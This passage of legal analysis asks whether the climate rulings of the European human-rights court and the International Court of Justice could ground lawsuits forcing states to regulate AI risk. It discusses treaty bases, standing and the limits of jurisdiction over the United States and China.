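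The climate courts could also rely on treaties in which states had accepted a temperature goal and a duty to cut emissions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to assess and reduce risks to human rights, but it sets no limit on total risk. A court could find that a state with no AI safety rules was in breach, but it would have little basis for saying how strict the rules must be.

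Standing is a further obstacle. The European court let an association sue because of the special features of climate change, but made it very hard for individuals to do so. It might not extend that exception to a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. An applicant would do better to start with a documented harm, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, and ask whether the state's precautions were adequate.

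*KlimaSeniorinnen* is the closest precedent for this route. The judgment binds Switzerland, and courts in other European states generally follow the Strasbourg court's reading of the convention. In an AI case, it would be only a persuasive analogy, because the judges tied much of their reasoning to climate change. The International Court of Justice's opinion could persuade courts more widely, particularly on the duty to co-operate, but it is not binding and also concerns climate change.

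Neither ruling gives people a practical way to sue the governments with the most control over AI. The United States is outside the European convention. It has ratified the UN covenant that protects the right to life, but declared that its courts cannot apply the covenant's main provisions without further legislation. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. A court could order a European government to regulate the models sold in its market, but the companies could continue to train them elsewhere.
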